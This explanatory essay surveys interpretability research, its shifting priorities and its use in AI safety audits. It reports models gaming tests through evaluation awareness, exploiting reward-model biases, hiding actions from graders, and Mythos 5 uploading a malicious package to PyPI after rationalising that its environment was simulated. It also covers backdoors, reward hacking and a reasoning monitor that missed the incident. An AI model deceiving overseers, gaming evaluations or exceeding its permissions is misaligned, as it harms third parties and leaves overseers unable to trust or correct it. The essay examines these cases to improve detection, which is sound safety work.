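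Another commenter argues that pragmatic methods can ultimately achieve less than ambitious ones. If developers use a probe's warnings to decide how to train a model, they may end up selecting models whose bad reasoning the probe doesn't detect. Someone who understood the cause of the bad reasoning could correct it directly. The commenter accepts that pragmatic work is useful and objects only to the field abandoning ambitious work.

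### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar shift on 3 December 2026. Jack Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how those interact. The team now favours research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

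One of Lindsey's reasons is that reading what models write may become a less reliable way to catch problems, because more of their thinking now happens outside the chain of thought. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes monitors that inspect activations directly more urgent.

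The second reason is that models have misbehaved in ways that need investigating. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time or which details of the situation influenced it, and Lindsey regards these as natural questions for interpretability. The team also wants to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment.

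Anthropic still does some basic science. The team studies model cognition at several levels of abstraction, and generalisation, or how behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's improved J-lens is part of this work, since it reads out the intermediate concepts a model uses as it reasons.

The two companies' teams now have similar aims but work differently. According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey finds measurable tasks useful for checking a final result but not very helpful along the way. His group starts with an interesting question or a strange behaviour and tries many tools until someone works out what is going on.

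### Was the original aim a mistake?

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, thinks the original programme's failure was foreseeable. In a May 2025 essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, he and Laura Hiscott argued that large networks are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, and that no explanation short enough for people to grasp could capture how one works. They recommended studying how a whole network represents concepts instead of building up from its smallest parts. When DeepMind's team announced its change, Hendrycks said he had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of safety problems for this reason. He also said the approach had stayed dominant because the field admired a few leading people.

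DeepMind's experience supports his argument against complete reverse engineering, but the argument is weaker against partial explanations. Hershey and Chase found out which part of a phage enters a bacterium, even though nobody can keep track of everything that happens in a living cell. His preferred methods include probing and steering, which DeepMind's team also uses, so the team's change in approach has narrowed the practical disagreement.

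Another complaint is that the field has never agreed on what would count as success. Some researchers want explanations that people can follow. Others want a scientific account that survives experiments, whether or not it is useful. A third group wants to debug models the way engineers debug software, by finding the mechanism behind a fault, changing it, and proving that the change causes no harm on a specified set of inputs. Similarly, a software engineer may be able to prove that one routine in a web browser never misuses memory, but can't prove that the browser will never crash.

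Researchers judge the same work differently depending on which of these goals they hold. The explanation of how a network does clock arithmetic, for example, is a success only by the scientific standard. Debugging with proofs would satisfy more people, but it is a long way off, because researchers have obtained strong guarantees for only some of the tiny networks that combine shuffles.

A field can progress without agreeing on its final goal. Franklin explained the Leyden jar without knowing what a finished theory of electricity would look like. But disagreement makes it harder to end a line of work, because researchers can defend a disappointing result by appealing to a different goal. For example, when SAEs did poorly on known concepts, their supporters replied that SAEs are really for discovering unknown ones. That reply would have been more convincing if they had named this purpose before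 the poor results.

### Two communities with one name

People also disagree about who belongs to the field. In their 2024 paper *Mechanistic?*, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of "mechanistic":

- The narrow technical sense covers only work that makes causal claims about how a network produces its behaviour.
- The broad technical sense covers any study of a network's internals.
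- The narrow cultural sense means work by a particular community, which calls itself mechanistic.
- The broad cultural sense covers the whole field of interpretability, especially for language models.

A probe that finds information in a network's activations counts as mechanistic interpretability in the broad technical sense but not in the narrow one, because the network may never use that information. Even a causal experiment, which counts in the narrow technical sense, might not count in the narrow cultural sense if a computational linguist ran it.

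Saphra and Wiegreffe explain the confusion by describing two communities that developed separately. One came from natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. Its members studied questions such as whether language models learn grammar, and from 2018 they had their own workshop, BlackboxNLP. They used probes, argued about whether attention explains a model's decisions, and were running causal experiments on language models by 2020. The other community formed around Olah's work on image classifiers and later Anthropic's work on language models. It had close ties to AI safety and published much of its work on company websites and internet forums. Because the two communities published in different places, researchers in one could easily miss the other's findings.

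The split partly resembles the one between Kuhn's schools of early electricians, who disagreed about what electricity was. These two communities, however, differed more in their training, their motives and where they published than in their views of what networks are. Such differences can waste effort, but new collaborations can reduce them without first settling a dispute about the nature of networks.

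There are signs that the language-processing and safety communities are merging. Many language-processing researchers now call their work mechanistic too, and BlackboxNLP based its 2025 contest on the MIB benchmark. Sharkey and colleagues' *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which a machine-learning journal published in September 2025, has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard, MIT, EleutherAI and several safety organisations. Because many of them come from the safety side, the author list is better evidence that companies, universities and safety groups work together than that the two communities have merged.

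The people who disagree about aims are also in closer contact than rival schools in Kuhn's sense, which read each other's books but don't usually help to edit them. Nanda and Lindsey are both co-authors of *Open Problems*. Both commented on drafts of Gao's defence of full understanding, and Lindsey commented on the DeepMind post.

A third group remains more separate. It looks for mathematical laws of deep learning, such as how a network's errors fall as the network grows. An April 2026 paper on a scientific theory of deep learning places interpretability alongside this work rather than treating it as part of it. The division makes some sense, because a law about averages over millions of neurons may be no help in working out what a single neuron does, just as you can't work out a molecule's path from the temperature of the gas. But it means agreement among interpretability researchers would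 not by itself give the study of neural networks a single framework.

### A shared aim or a lost theory?

The changes at Google DeepMind and Anthropic could be a sign of consolidation. The teams now agree on which problems are urgent, including hidden reasoning and unexplained misbehaviour, and they judge methods by whether they help with those problems. Kuhn thought paradigms win support by solving a few problems researchers already regard as acute, so agreeing on such a list could be an early step towards a paradigm. AI research consolidated in this way in the 1980s, when speech researchers accepted a common score even though they shared no theory of language.

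However, the two teams did not reach this position independently. Nanda and colleagues present Lindsey's practical work on an earlier Claude model as a main example of what they want to do. The teams also have no common score to show whose method is better, as DARPA's contests did, because each tests many of its methods on its own company's models, which outsiders can't fully inspect.

The changes could equally mean that researchers have lost confidence that a network splits into units which people can list and understand, an idea that held much of the field together. Two large teams moved resources away from this programme before anyone had settled what the units are. Some newer tools can be used without any theory of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model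 to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. Unlike an SAE, this method doesn't assume that an activation is a sum of separate features. It also doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so they checked the important ones by other means.

The ambitious programme still has support elsewhere. Cammarata, at Goodfire, says that the retrained version of InceptionV1 is the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. He wants researchers to do "rapid normal science" on networks' own neurons, with AI agents running many of the experiments. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in this work when OpenAI discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire. Such commercial interest could fund tests of Cammarata's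 claims, though it isn't evidence for them.

Loss of confidence explains much of DeepMind's change. Its researchers say that their predictions about SAEs failed and that complete reverse engineering still seems far off. Anthropic's change fits better with a rise in demand for interpretability work. A company whose models have broken into real systems has good reason to have its interpretability team find out why, even if the team's older research was going well. The whole field did not lose a theory in either case, since some researchers had never accepted that SAEs find a network's true units.

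A shared aim is also weaker evidence of maturity than a shared theory. Physicians agreed for centuries that their aim was to cure the sick, while many believed that illness came from an imbalance of four bodily fluids. The agreement on safety problems would be a stronger sign of consolidation if teams that solved them separately came to rely on the same account of what happens inside a network. If each team instead uses tools it chose by trial and error, interpretability could become a useful branch of engineering without having a common theory.

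## What has interpretability already done for alignment?

Since 2025, Anthropic has used interpretability tools to audit models before release, and some of those audits changed what the company concluded. A field can be useful before it consolidates. Manufacturers used chemistry long before chemists agreed on atomic weights, and interpretability researchers still disagree about a network's basic units. It is less clear how much the theories behind the tools contributed to the audits.

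### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Developers test a model's alignment partly with honeypots, invented scenarios that give it an opportunity to misbehave. The results are informative only if the model would behave the same way outside a test. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. But the model often remarked that it was being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it meant the model might have behaved well only because it recognised the tests.

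Anthropic's researchers therefore tried to weaken the model's internal recognition of tests:

1. They compared versions of the model from different points in training to find SAE features that had become more active on honeypots. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, these included features for "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety".
2. They found other directions by contrasting pairs of prompts. Hua, in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, gives the example of telling the model that what follows is either fiction or a real scenario.
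3. They subtracted these directions from the model's activations while it worked through test scenarios.
4. They compared how often the altered and unaltered models mentioned being tested, and how often they misbehaved.

Researchers usually turn contrasting prompts into a direction d by subtracting the average activation for "real" prompts from the average for "fiction" prompts. They then steer the model by subtracting αd from each activation, which can also weaken related concepts. Suppose d has length one, α = 2, and an activation extends 3 units along d. Steering leaves 1 unit along d and doesn't change readings at right angles to it. But a reading along a direction at 60 degrees to d also falls by 1 unit, because 2 × cos 60° = 1.

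The altered model mentioned tests less often and, in some settings, misbehaved more. Researchers at Google DeepMind, who treat the case as an example to follow, put its rate of misalignment at roughly 8%. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes two of the scenarios. In one, the model had to build the best possible content filter and could access real user data marked "do not use". The unaltered model left the data out, but with the "fake or suspicious content" feature inhibited, the model used it while writing that this broke the rules. In the other, the model managed a mine whose toxic runoff reached nearby villages. The unaltered model refused to take part because the scenario looked like a test, while the altered one kept up production even after a clinic reported 47 poisoned patients.

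The experiment shows that the 0% score depended partly on the model recognising tests. The 8% figure is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in ordinary use, because the scenarios were built to tempt the model and the experiment pushed its activations away from their normal values. The inhibited feature may also represent suspicion in general. If so, inhibiting it could make the model less careful about wrongdoing as well as less aware of tests. None of the altered versions behaved worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1.

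Anthropic also checked whether these features predict misbehaviour when nobody interferes with them. Its researchers collected ten answers to each of 100 honeypots from an earlier version of the model, because the final version mentioned tests too often to leave enough cases for comparison. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the features predicted misbehaviour only weakly, though better than chance, so most of the variation had other causes.

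DeepMind's researchers go beyond the evidence when they describe Sonnet 4.5 as deliberately choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. As Anthropic points out, recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles. Anthropic did not know the mechanism, but the result was still useful because it showed that the original score should not be taken at face value.

### A model with a planted objective

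In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues created a case in which the right answer was known, unlike in the Sonnet 4.5 case. They trained a language model to pursue high scores from reward models, which are programs that rate a model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit most of these biases. The model also exploited others that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits.

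Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that had its weights and training data found the objective. Between them, they used SAEs, searches of the training data and attempts to make the model reveal its objective. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

The game shows that people can find a hidden objective, but not how much interpretability helped. The three successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, and the data included documents about the biases that the model exploited. A team that found those documents had most of the answer. Measuring what SAEs add would require giving one team only the weights and another only the data.

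Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later had AI agents investigate the same model with natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. These agents found the root cause of the misalignment more effectively than agents with other tools, and they could succeed without the training data. This is better evidence that looking inside a model helps, although researchers had planted the flaw.

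### Descriptions of unwritten reasoning

Training rewards a natural language autoencoder for making this error small, where h is the original activation and ĥ is the one it rebuilds from the description:

‖h − ĥ‖²

The finished versions explain 60% to 80% of the variation in activations, so their error is 20% to 40% of the error from always guessing the average activation.

Their clearest practical success came during the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes answered an English prompt in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian, and well before any Russian appeared, the descriptions referred to a user whose first language was "really" Russian. The prompt mentioned vodka, which might have explained this, but the model still replied in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions led them to examine the training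 data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English paired with replies that hadn't. The descriptions alone would have been weak evidence, but the faulty data are much stronger because people can check them without trusting the tool.

Editing a description of a model's activations can also change what the model does. Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyming couplet with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

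The descriptions are often wrong in detail. For a text about a dynasty, a description might name a king the text never mentions. They are usually right about the general theme, and claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Auditors can therefore use the descriptions as leads but have to confirm them another way.

Checking the descriptions is hardest for evaluation awareness, because nobody can directly observe whether a model thinks a scenario is a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead checked whether the descriptions changed as expected. The descriptions mentioned tests more often for evaluation transcripts than for real use, and less often after researchers made a scenario more realistic.

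Anthropic has continued to look inside its models in later audits. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary, researchers trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model for the assessment in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*. They used gradients to estimate which features mattered most to an action. The features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The Institute for Security and Technology reports in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that features related to concealment were active during some rule-breaking. In one training episode, the model's internal reasoning was about hiding its actions from the grader, but its notes didn't mention this.

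Anthropic makes similar claims in the system cards for two later models. It says its analyses indicate that Claude Mythos 5 is aware that its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. It also found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, though the effects on behaviour have so far been modest. The problem addressed by the steering experiment on Sonnet 4.5 has therefore persisted in newer models.

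### Investigations of real break-ins

In 2026 Anthropic found four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In July the company said the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models wrote about their beliefs.

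In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. Investigators edited the evidence it had received and restarted it from various points in the record. Stronger hints that the internet was real barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The investigators also showed single pieces of evidence to fresh copies of the model, which were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. They concluded that Mythos 5's reasoning had been biased towards continuing its task.

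None of these experiments required looking inside the model. The interpretability results supported the same conclusion but added less evidence. They weakly suggested that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or overstated its internal confidence. They also weakly suggested that a second model, an internal research version, had rationalised the evidence to pursue its task. Anthropic did not find a definitive root cause for the biased reasoning, and it acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

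The investigation also found that a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the PyPI incident, because the reasoning made the monitor classify the environment as simulated. A monitor that reads activations might be harder to mislead, but nobody has shown that one would have caught this incident. Lindsey says that Anthropic's interpretability team has invested significantly in such investigations, including one into a separate incident during testing by the UK AI Security Institute.

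### Neurons, probes and steering as everyday tools

Most tools for detecting or steering a concept need labelled examples or a trained dictionary. In November 2026 Shone and Dunlap tested whether a model's own neurons could do this without any extra training. They had either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search pick neurons for a concept, based on the passages that activated each neuron most, automated descriptions of those passages, and the words that the neuron makes more likely. They then used a neuron's activity to detect the concept, and used the fixed vector that the neuron normally adds to the model's running total for steering.

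In open-weight models, these neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons are therefore most useful when nobody has labelled examples yet, as with a newly discovered kind of misuse.

Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had planted. Some models had backdoors, behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. Others had become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, or had picked up a trait from data that seemed unrelated to it. Fine-tuning appeared to reuse functions that neurons already had, which may be why the comparison helped.

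Researchers used the same approach to test public models that had supposedly forgotten dangerous facts about cybersecurity through "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and some worked rather like a backdoor. A developer who looked only at the model's wrong answers could easily think the knowledge was gone.

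Probes have been useful for monitoring. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing its task. The company trained probes that detect this signal with little enough computation to run in real time. False alarms matter as much as missed cases for such a monitor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 in every million actions are harmful, and a probe catches all 10 but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. About 1% of its roughly 1,010 alarms will be real. Such a probe may be very good for choosing which actions to inspect more closely, but a poor basis for shutting a model down automatically.

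A direction that helps detect a behavior may also be useless for controlling it. In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by steering. Anthropic had earlier used six questions to build probes that detect such models. Steering along a direction built from the same questions worked no better than steering along random ones. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who suspects a backdoor would not normally know its trigger. They also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers.

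### Do the useful tools need the disputed theories?

If the most useful tools depend least on the disputed theories, interpretability's usefulness says little about whether those theories are true. The cases differ in this respect:

| Use | Tool | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Finding signs of evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5 | SAE | Some SAE features correspond to meaningful concepts |
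| Weakening evaluation awareness | Steering | Some direction affects the behaviour |
| Finding the planted objective | SAEs, training data and prompts | No single theory, since the teams used several methods |
| Tracing Opus 4.6's replies in Russian | Natural language autoencoder | Text can capture much of an activation |
| Detecting reward hacking | Probe | A simple classifier can read the signal |
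| Auditing fine-tuned models | Neurons | Some neurons have roles that people can describe |
| Explaining the PyPI incident | Mainly edited reruns | No theory of a network's units |

The claim largely holds for detection and control. A probe for reward hacking would work equally well whether a network's true units were neurons, SAE features or pieces of the weights. This agrees with earlier results in which simple probes and prompting beat SAEs when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or control.

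Discovering unknown concepts is different from detecting known ones, because a researcher can't write contrasting prompts for a concept that nobody has thought of. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, SAEs produced a list of features that had grown during training, including one labeled "rationalism and AI safety", which is not an obvious label to think of in advance. The Mythos Preview audit used SAEs in a similar way. Both audits are counterexamples to the claim that only theory-free tools have been useful, and they support the reply that SAEs are better at finding unknown concepts than at detecting known ones.

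These results still give little support to the theory behind SAEs, because an SAE can work when the theory is only roughly right. It could split some concepts, miss others, and still supply one direction that changes behaviour when researchers subtract it. The steering experiment tested only that direction. Natural language autoencoders also show that unsupervised discovery can work without assuming that an activation is a sum of separate features.

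The theories did help people invent the tools. Researchers built SAEs because they believed in superposition, and without that belief Anthropic might not have had a list of features to inspect in 2025. Similarly, Franklin's ideas about pointed metal led him to the lightning rod, though he was partly wrong about how it would protect a building. A wrong theory can lead to a useful tool, which is one reason not to judge a theory only by its products.

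### Is usefulness itself a sign of consolidation?

A commenter on Google DeepMind's announcement of its pragmatic approach argued that solving problems like evaluation awareness proves that a field has a paradigm. The commenter quoted Kuhn's remark that paradigms gain their status by solving a few acute problems better than their competitors do. If that is right, practical success helps a field consolidate as well as resulting from consolidation.

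The Sonnet 4.5 case fits this description in some ways. The problem was acute, since a company needed to know whether to trust its own safety tests. The solution was partial, but Kuhn did not expect a new paradigm to solve any problem completely, and thought its early success was largely a promise. Other researchers have also started to build on the case, which is how an exemplar spreads. DeepMind's team uses it as a worked example, and Hua worked on a similar project with models trained to act differently in tests.

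Kuhn's requirement that a school outperform its competitors is harder to meet. SAE features and contrasting prompts both supplied usable directions, so the result did not favour one school over another. Lightning rods likewise worked whether electricity was one fluid or two, so their success could not settle that dispute. To settle the one in interpretability, the rival schools would need to attempt the same audits, and one school's tools would have to keep finding problems that the others miss.

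Researchers can settle on common practices before they agree on a theory, as speech researchers did when they accepted a common score. In its report on Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic recommended making audits of a model's internals a standard part of safety testing before release, and it has continued the practice in later system cards. If other developers adopt it and publish comparable results, interpretability researchers will have shared problems and methods, though they may still not agree on what features are.

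### No certificate of safety

In all these successes, researchers found a problem or a reason to distrust a test. No method can yet certify that a model is safe. A probe that detects nothing may have missed a kind of misbehaviour absent from its training examples, and an auditor who finds no hidden objective may have looked for the wrong thing. The PyPI incident is a warning because Mythos 5 had been through an alignment assessment that included interpretability.

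Barez and colleagues write that it isn't clear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable and sufficient for the crucial failures that behavioural tests handle badly. They also list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety. A convincing but incomplete explanation could do harm by persuading a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

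Anthropic notes that even a perfect understanding of how a model behaves in contrived tests would probably not be enough to make researchers confident about how it behaves in the real world. They would also need to observe the model in realistic, high-stakes situations, or have good grounds for predicting that the mechanisms they found in tests will work the same way there.

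## Could interpretability mature in time to help?

People can already use interpretability to find some faults in AI models, but they would need far more dependable tools to trust a very capable system based on what researchers found inside it. Whether such tools arrive in time depends on how long discoveries usually take to become dependable and how soon AI becomes so capable that people need them.

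### How long discoveries take to become useful

Medicine has good data on these delays, because researchers publish both the first description of a treatment and its later trials. In 2008 Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues traced the treatments studied in papers with more than 1,000 citations back to their first descriptions. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, a review of research on such delays, reports that the median time from first description to highly cited paper was 24 years, and that the middle half of cases took between 14 and 44 years. The first specific use came anywhere from 0 to 221 years after the first description.

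Because the researchers started from famous treatments, they counted only successes. An earlier study, *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003), instead followed 101 articles that six major journals had published between 1979 and 1983, all of which clearly stated that their discovery might treat or prevent disease. Only about 25% of the articles had led to a clinical trial after 20 years, according to *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine*. Only five led to a licence for clinical use, as Elliott reported in *Translation frustration* (2004). So a typical promising discovery takes more than 20 years to reach a trial, if it ever does.

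The length of the delay also depends heavily on which events researchers measure from and to. The last row of this table comes from *High-precision information retrieval for rapid clinical guideline updates*, and the others from the review.

| Subject | From | To | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly cited treatments | First description | Highly cited paper | Median 24 |
| Drugs | Research that made the drug possible | Sale | 11 to 67, typically 28 |
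| Heart attack treatments | Clinical trial | Guideline | 6 to 13 |
| Statistical methods | First publication | Many citations | 4 to 6 |
| Cancer treatments in Germany | Start of first human trial | Guideline | About 9 on average |

Statistical methods may be the closest comparison for interpretability, because researchers can try a new method on existing data without waiting for patients to recover. But researchers can widely adopt a method before they know how well it works, as they did with sparse autoencoders.

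The German figures suggest that testing takes much longer than adoption. When a guideline relied on a large late-stage trial, the recommendation followed only 1.7 years after the trial's results came out.

Bricken and colleagues published their SAE results in October 2023, and Anthropic used SAEs to audit a model about two years later. That is faster than the medical delays, but the 24-year median covers the time until a treatment is the subject of a major study, which is harder to achieve than a first use. If SAEs took 24 years to become well-tested safety tools, they would be ready in 2047. The delays in the middle half of the medical cases would give dates from 2037 to 2067.

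### Steam engines before thermodynamics

A technology can also become dependable long before anyone has a theory of it. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of a coal mine. James Watt patented a much more efficient design in 1769. Sadi Carnot did not publish his theory of how much work an engine can get from heat until 1824, and physicists worked out the first two laws of thermodynamics around 1850. Engineers could improve the engine without the theory because they could test each change by measuring how much coal the engine burned and how much water it raised.

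The theory added something that no amount of tinkering could have. In its modern form, Carnot's result is that an engine can turn at most this share of its heat into work:

1 − T_cold/T_hot

Thermodynamics limits the efficiency of a heat engine with a boiler at 373 K (100 °C) and a condenser at 313 K (40 °C) to 16%, whatever its design. The limit applies even to engines that nobody has built yet. Safety researchers would like to make similar claims about model behaviour they have not observed. To do that, they probably need a theory as well as good tools.

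Trial and error also worked for steam engines because engineers could easily tell when one was wasteful. It works much less well on a model that hides its misbehaviour, because developers may not learn that a change has failed.

### How fast AI is improving

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The tasks are mostly in software. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. In January METR (2026) had put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or about 4.3 months.

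The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. If the trend continued, their horizons would reach 2,000 hours, about one working year, in autumn 2028. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that this would move the date by only about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It could still be biased if more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, because their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are.

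A more important limit is that these tasks have answers that people can check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers improve models by rewarding correct answers, which is harder when success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

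AI is also speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models have recently been improving about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution probably accounts for most of the increase. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and the public models alone would also be consistent with a smaller speedup.

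Forecasts of when AI will reach advanced capabilities differ by decades. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and found that AI could plausibly do nearly all of the company's AI research by the end of 2027. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when AI would outperform highly skilled professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. The median answer was 2050, assuming it happens this century.

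These dates conflict less than they seem to, because AI could automate AI research long before it can do every lawyer's or manager's job. OpenAI's date is also a company target rather than a neutral forecast, and the panel gave its answers before METR's November findings. Automated AI research is probably the more relevant milestone here, because a company that reaches it could produce much more capable models soon afterwards, before most other jobs change.

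### Amodei's goal for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly on a true "MRI for AI", a dependable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models, within 5 to 10 years.

Amodei worried that this would be too late. He thought AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, so by his own estimates the MRI might come three to nine years later. He argued that export controls on chips could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it for interpretability. Even a two-year lead would not have covered the shortest gap of three years. He also stressed that partial progress is useful, because every advance helps people find some problems.

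The evidence suggests the 2027 goal is still some way off. Interpretability has helped auditors find several real problems, but Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of anything as severe as the PyPI incident.

It would be hard to tell whether Anthropic had met the goal, because nobody knows how many problems a model has. Ecologists face the same difficulty when they count fish in a lake, and their solution might help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one team of auditors finds 12 problems in a model, a second team working separately finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's problems, so it probably found about half of all the problems, which would put the total at about 20. Between them the teams have found 16, leaving about 4. But this assumes all the problems are about equally easy to find. If some are invisible to every current tool,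 both teams will miss them and the estimate will be too low.

### Perfect measurements and quick experiments

Interpretability researchers have large advantages over medical researchers. They can read every weight and activation exactly, make identical copies of a network, and undo any change. An experiment may take minutes, and they don't have to recruit patients or wait for them to recover. Amodei thinks neuroscientists in particular should consider moving into the field, since data are much easier to collect from artificial networks than from brains.

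The J-lens shows how quickly a tool can improve under these conditions. Anthropic's researchers introduced it in 2026 to read out the concepts in a model's intermediate layers. Another project, the R-lens, made it more accurate in early layers. By October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey had combined that improvement with one of their own. They sorted activations into clusters, fitted a separate version of the lens to each cluster, and learned how much weight to give each version, which mostly meant discarding those that gave poor results. Their code is public, and users of the old lens can switch to the new one without changing anything else.

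Easy experiments don't guarantee a correct theory, however, as the long misreading of the car circuit showed.

### What AI agents could speed up

Some interpretability work is already too large for people to do by hand. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. One person labelling a feature every minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 250 years to finish, so the company used an AI system instead. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

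How much agents could shorten the whole effort depends mainly on how much of the work they can take over. As an illustration, suppose that dependable interpretability would take 20 years at the old pace, and that agents do 80% of the work 20 times faster. That 80% shrinks from 16 years to 0.8, but the remaining 4 years don't change, so the total is 4.8 years. In general, if agents do a share p of the work s times faster, the time is

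T = 20(1 − p) + 20p/s

Even infinitely fast agents could not get the total below 4 years if they did only 80% of the work. If they did 95% of it at the original 20-fold speedup, the total would be just under 2 years. This is Amdahl's law, and it means that researchers gain more by automating the remaining tasks than by making the automated ones even faster.

Something similar seems to be happening at Anthropic. The company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, yet its models are improving only about twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster the researchers must be working to produce that doubling:

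1. A model's capabilities depend on its training compute as well as on better algorithms. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must be improving about 2 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so the researchers' work must be going 4 to 9 times as fast.
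3. Each further improvement is harder to find. To keep up the faster pace, researchers now need a speedup of perhaps 10 times.

Cotra calls this estimate very uncertain, but it agrees with informal reports from Anthropic staff of a speedup of about 12 times. Faster labour might help interpretability more, because many parts of the field need relatively little computing power.

But AI agents speed up AI development as well as interpretability. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that dangerous AI is 6 years away at the old pace and dependable interpretability is 20 years away. If agents make both kinds of research 4 times as fast, dangerous AI is 1.5 years away and dependable interpretability is 5 years away. Dangerous AI still arrives first, but the gap falls from 14 years to 3.5.

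A smaller gap would make a deliberate slowdown more practical, if researchers could keep using agents for interpretability during it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* notes that Amodei has called for developers to coordinate on pacing frontier AI. If they did, interpretability might have time to catch up.

### Is checking the slow part?

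Checking causes most of the delay in medicine, and it could be the part of interpretability that agents speed up least, depending on the kind of check. A computer can test whether swapping one activation for another produces the predicted answer, or whether a written description of a neuron predicts its activity on new text. Agents can run such tests thousands of times and could also repeat old experiments that people haven't bothered to. The car circuit might have misled people for less time if agents had routinely retested the field's best-known examples.

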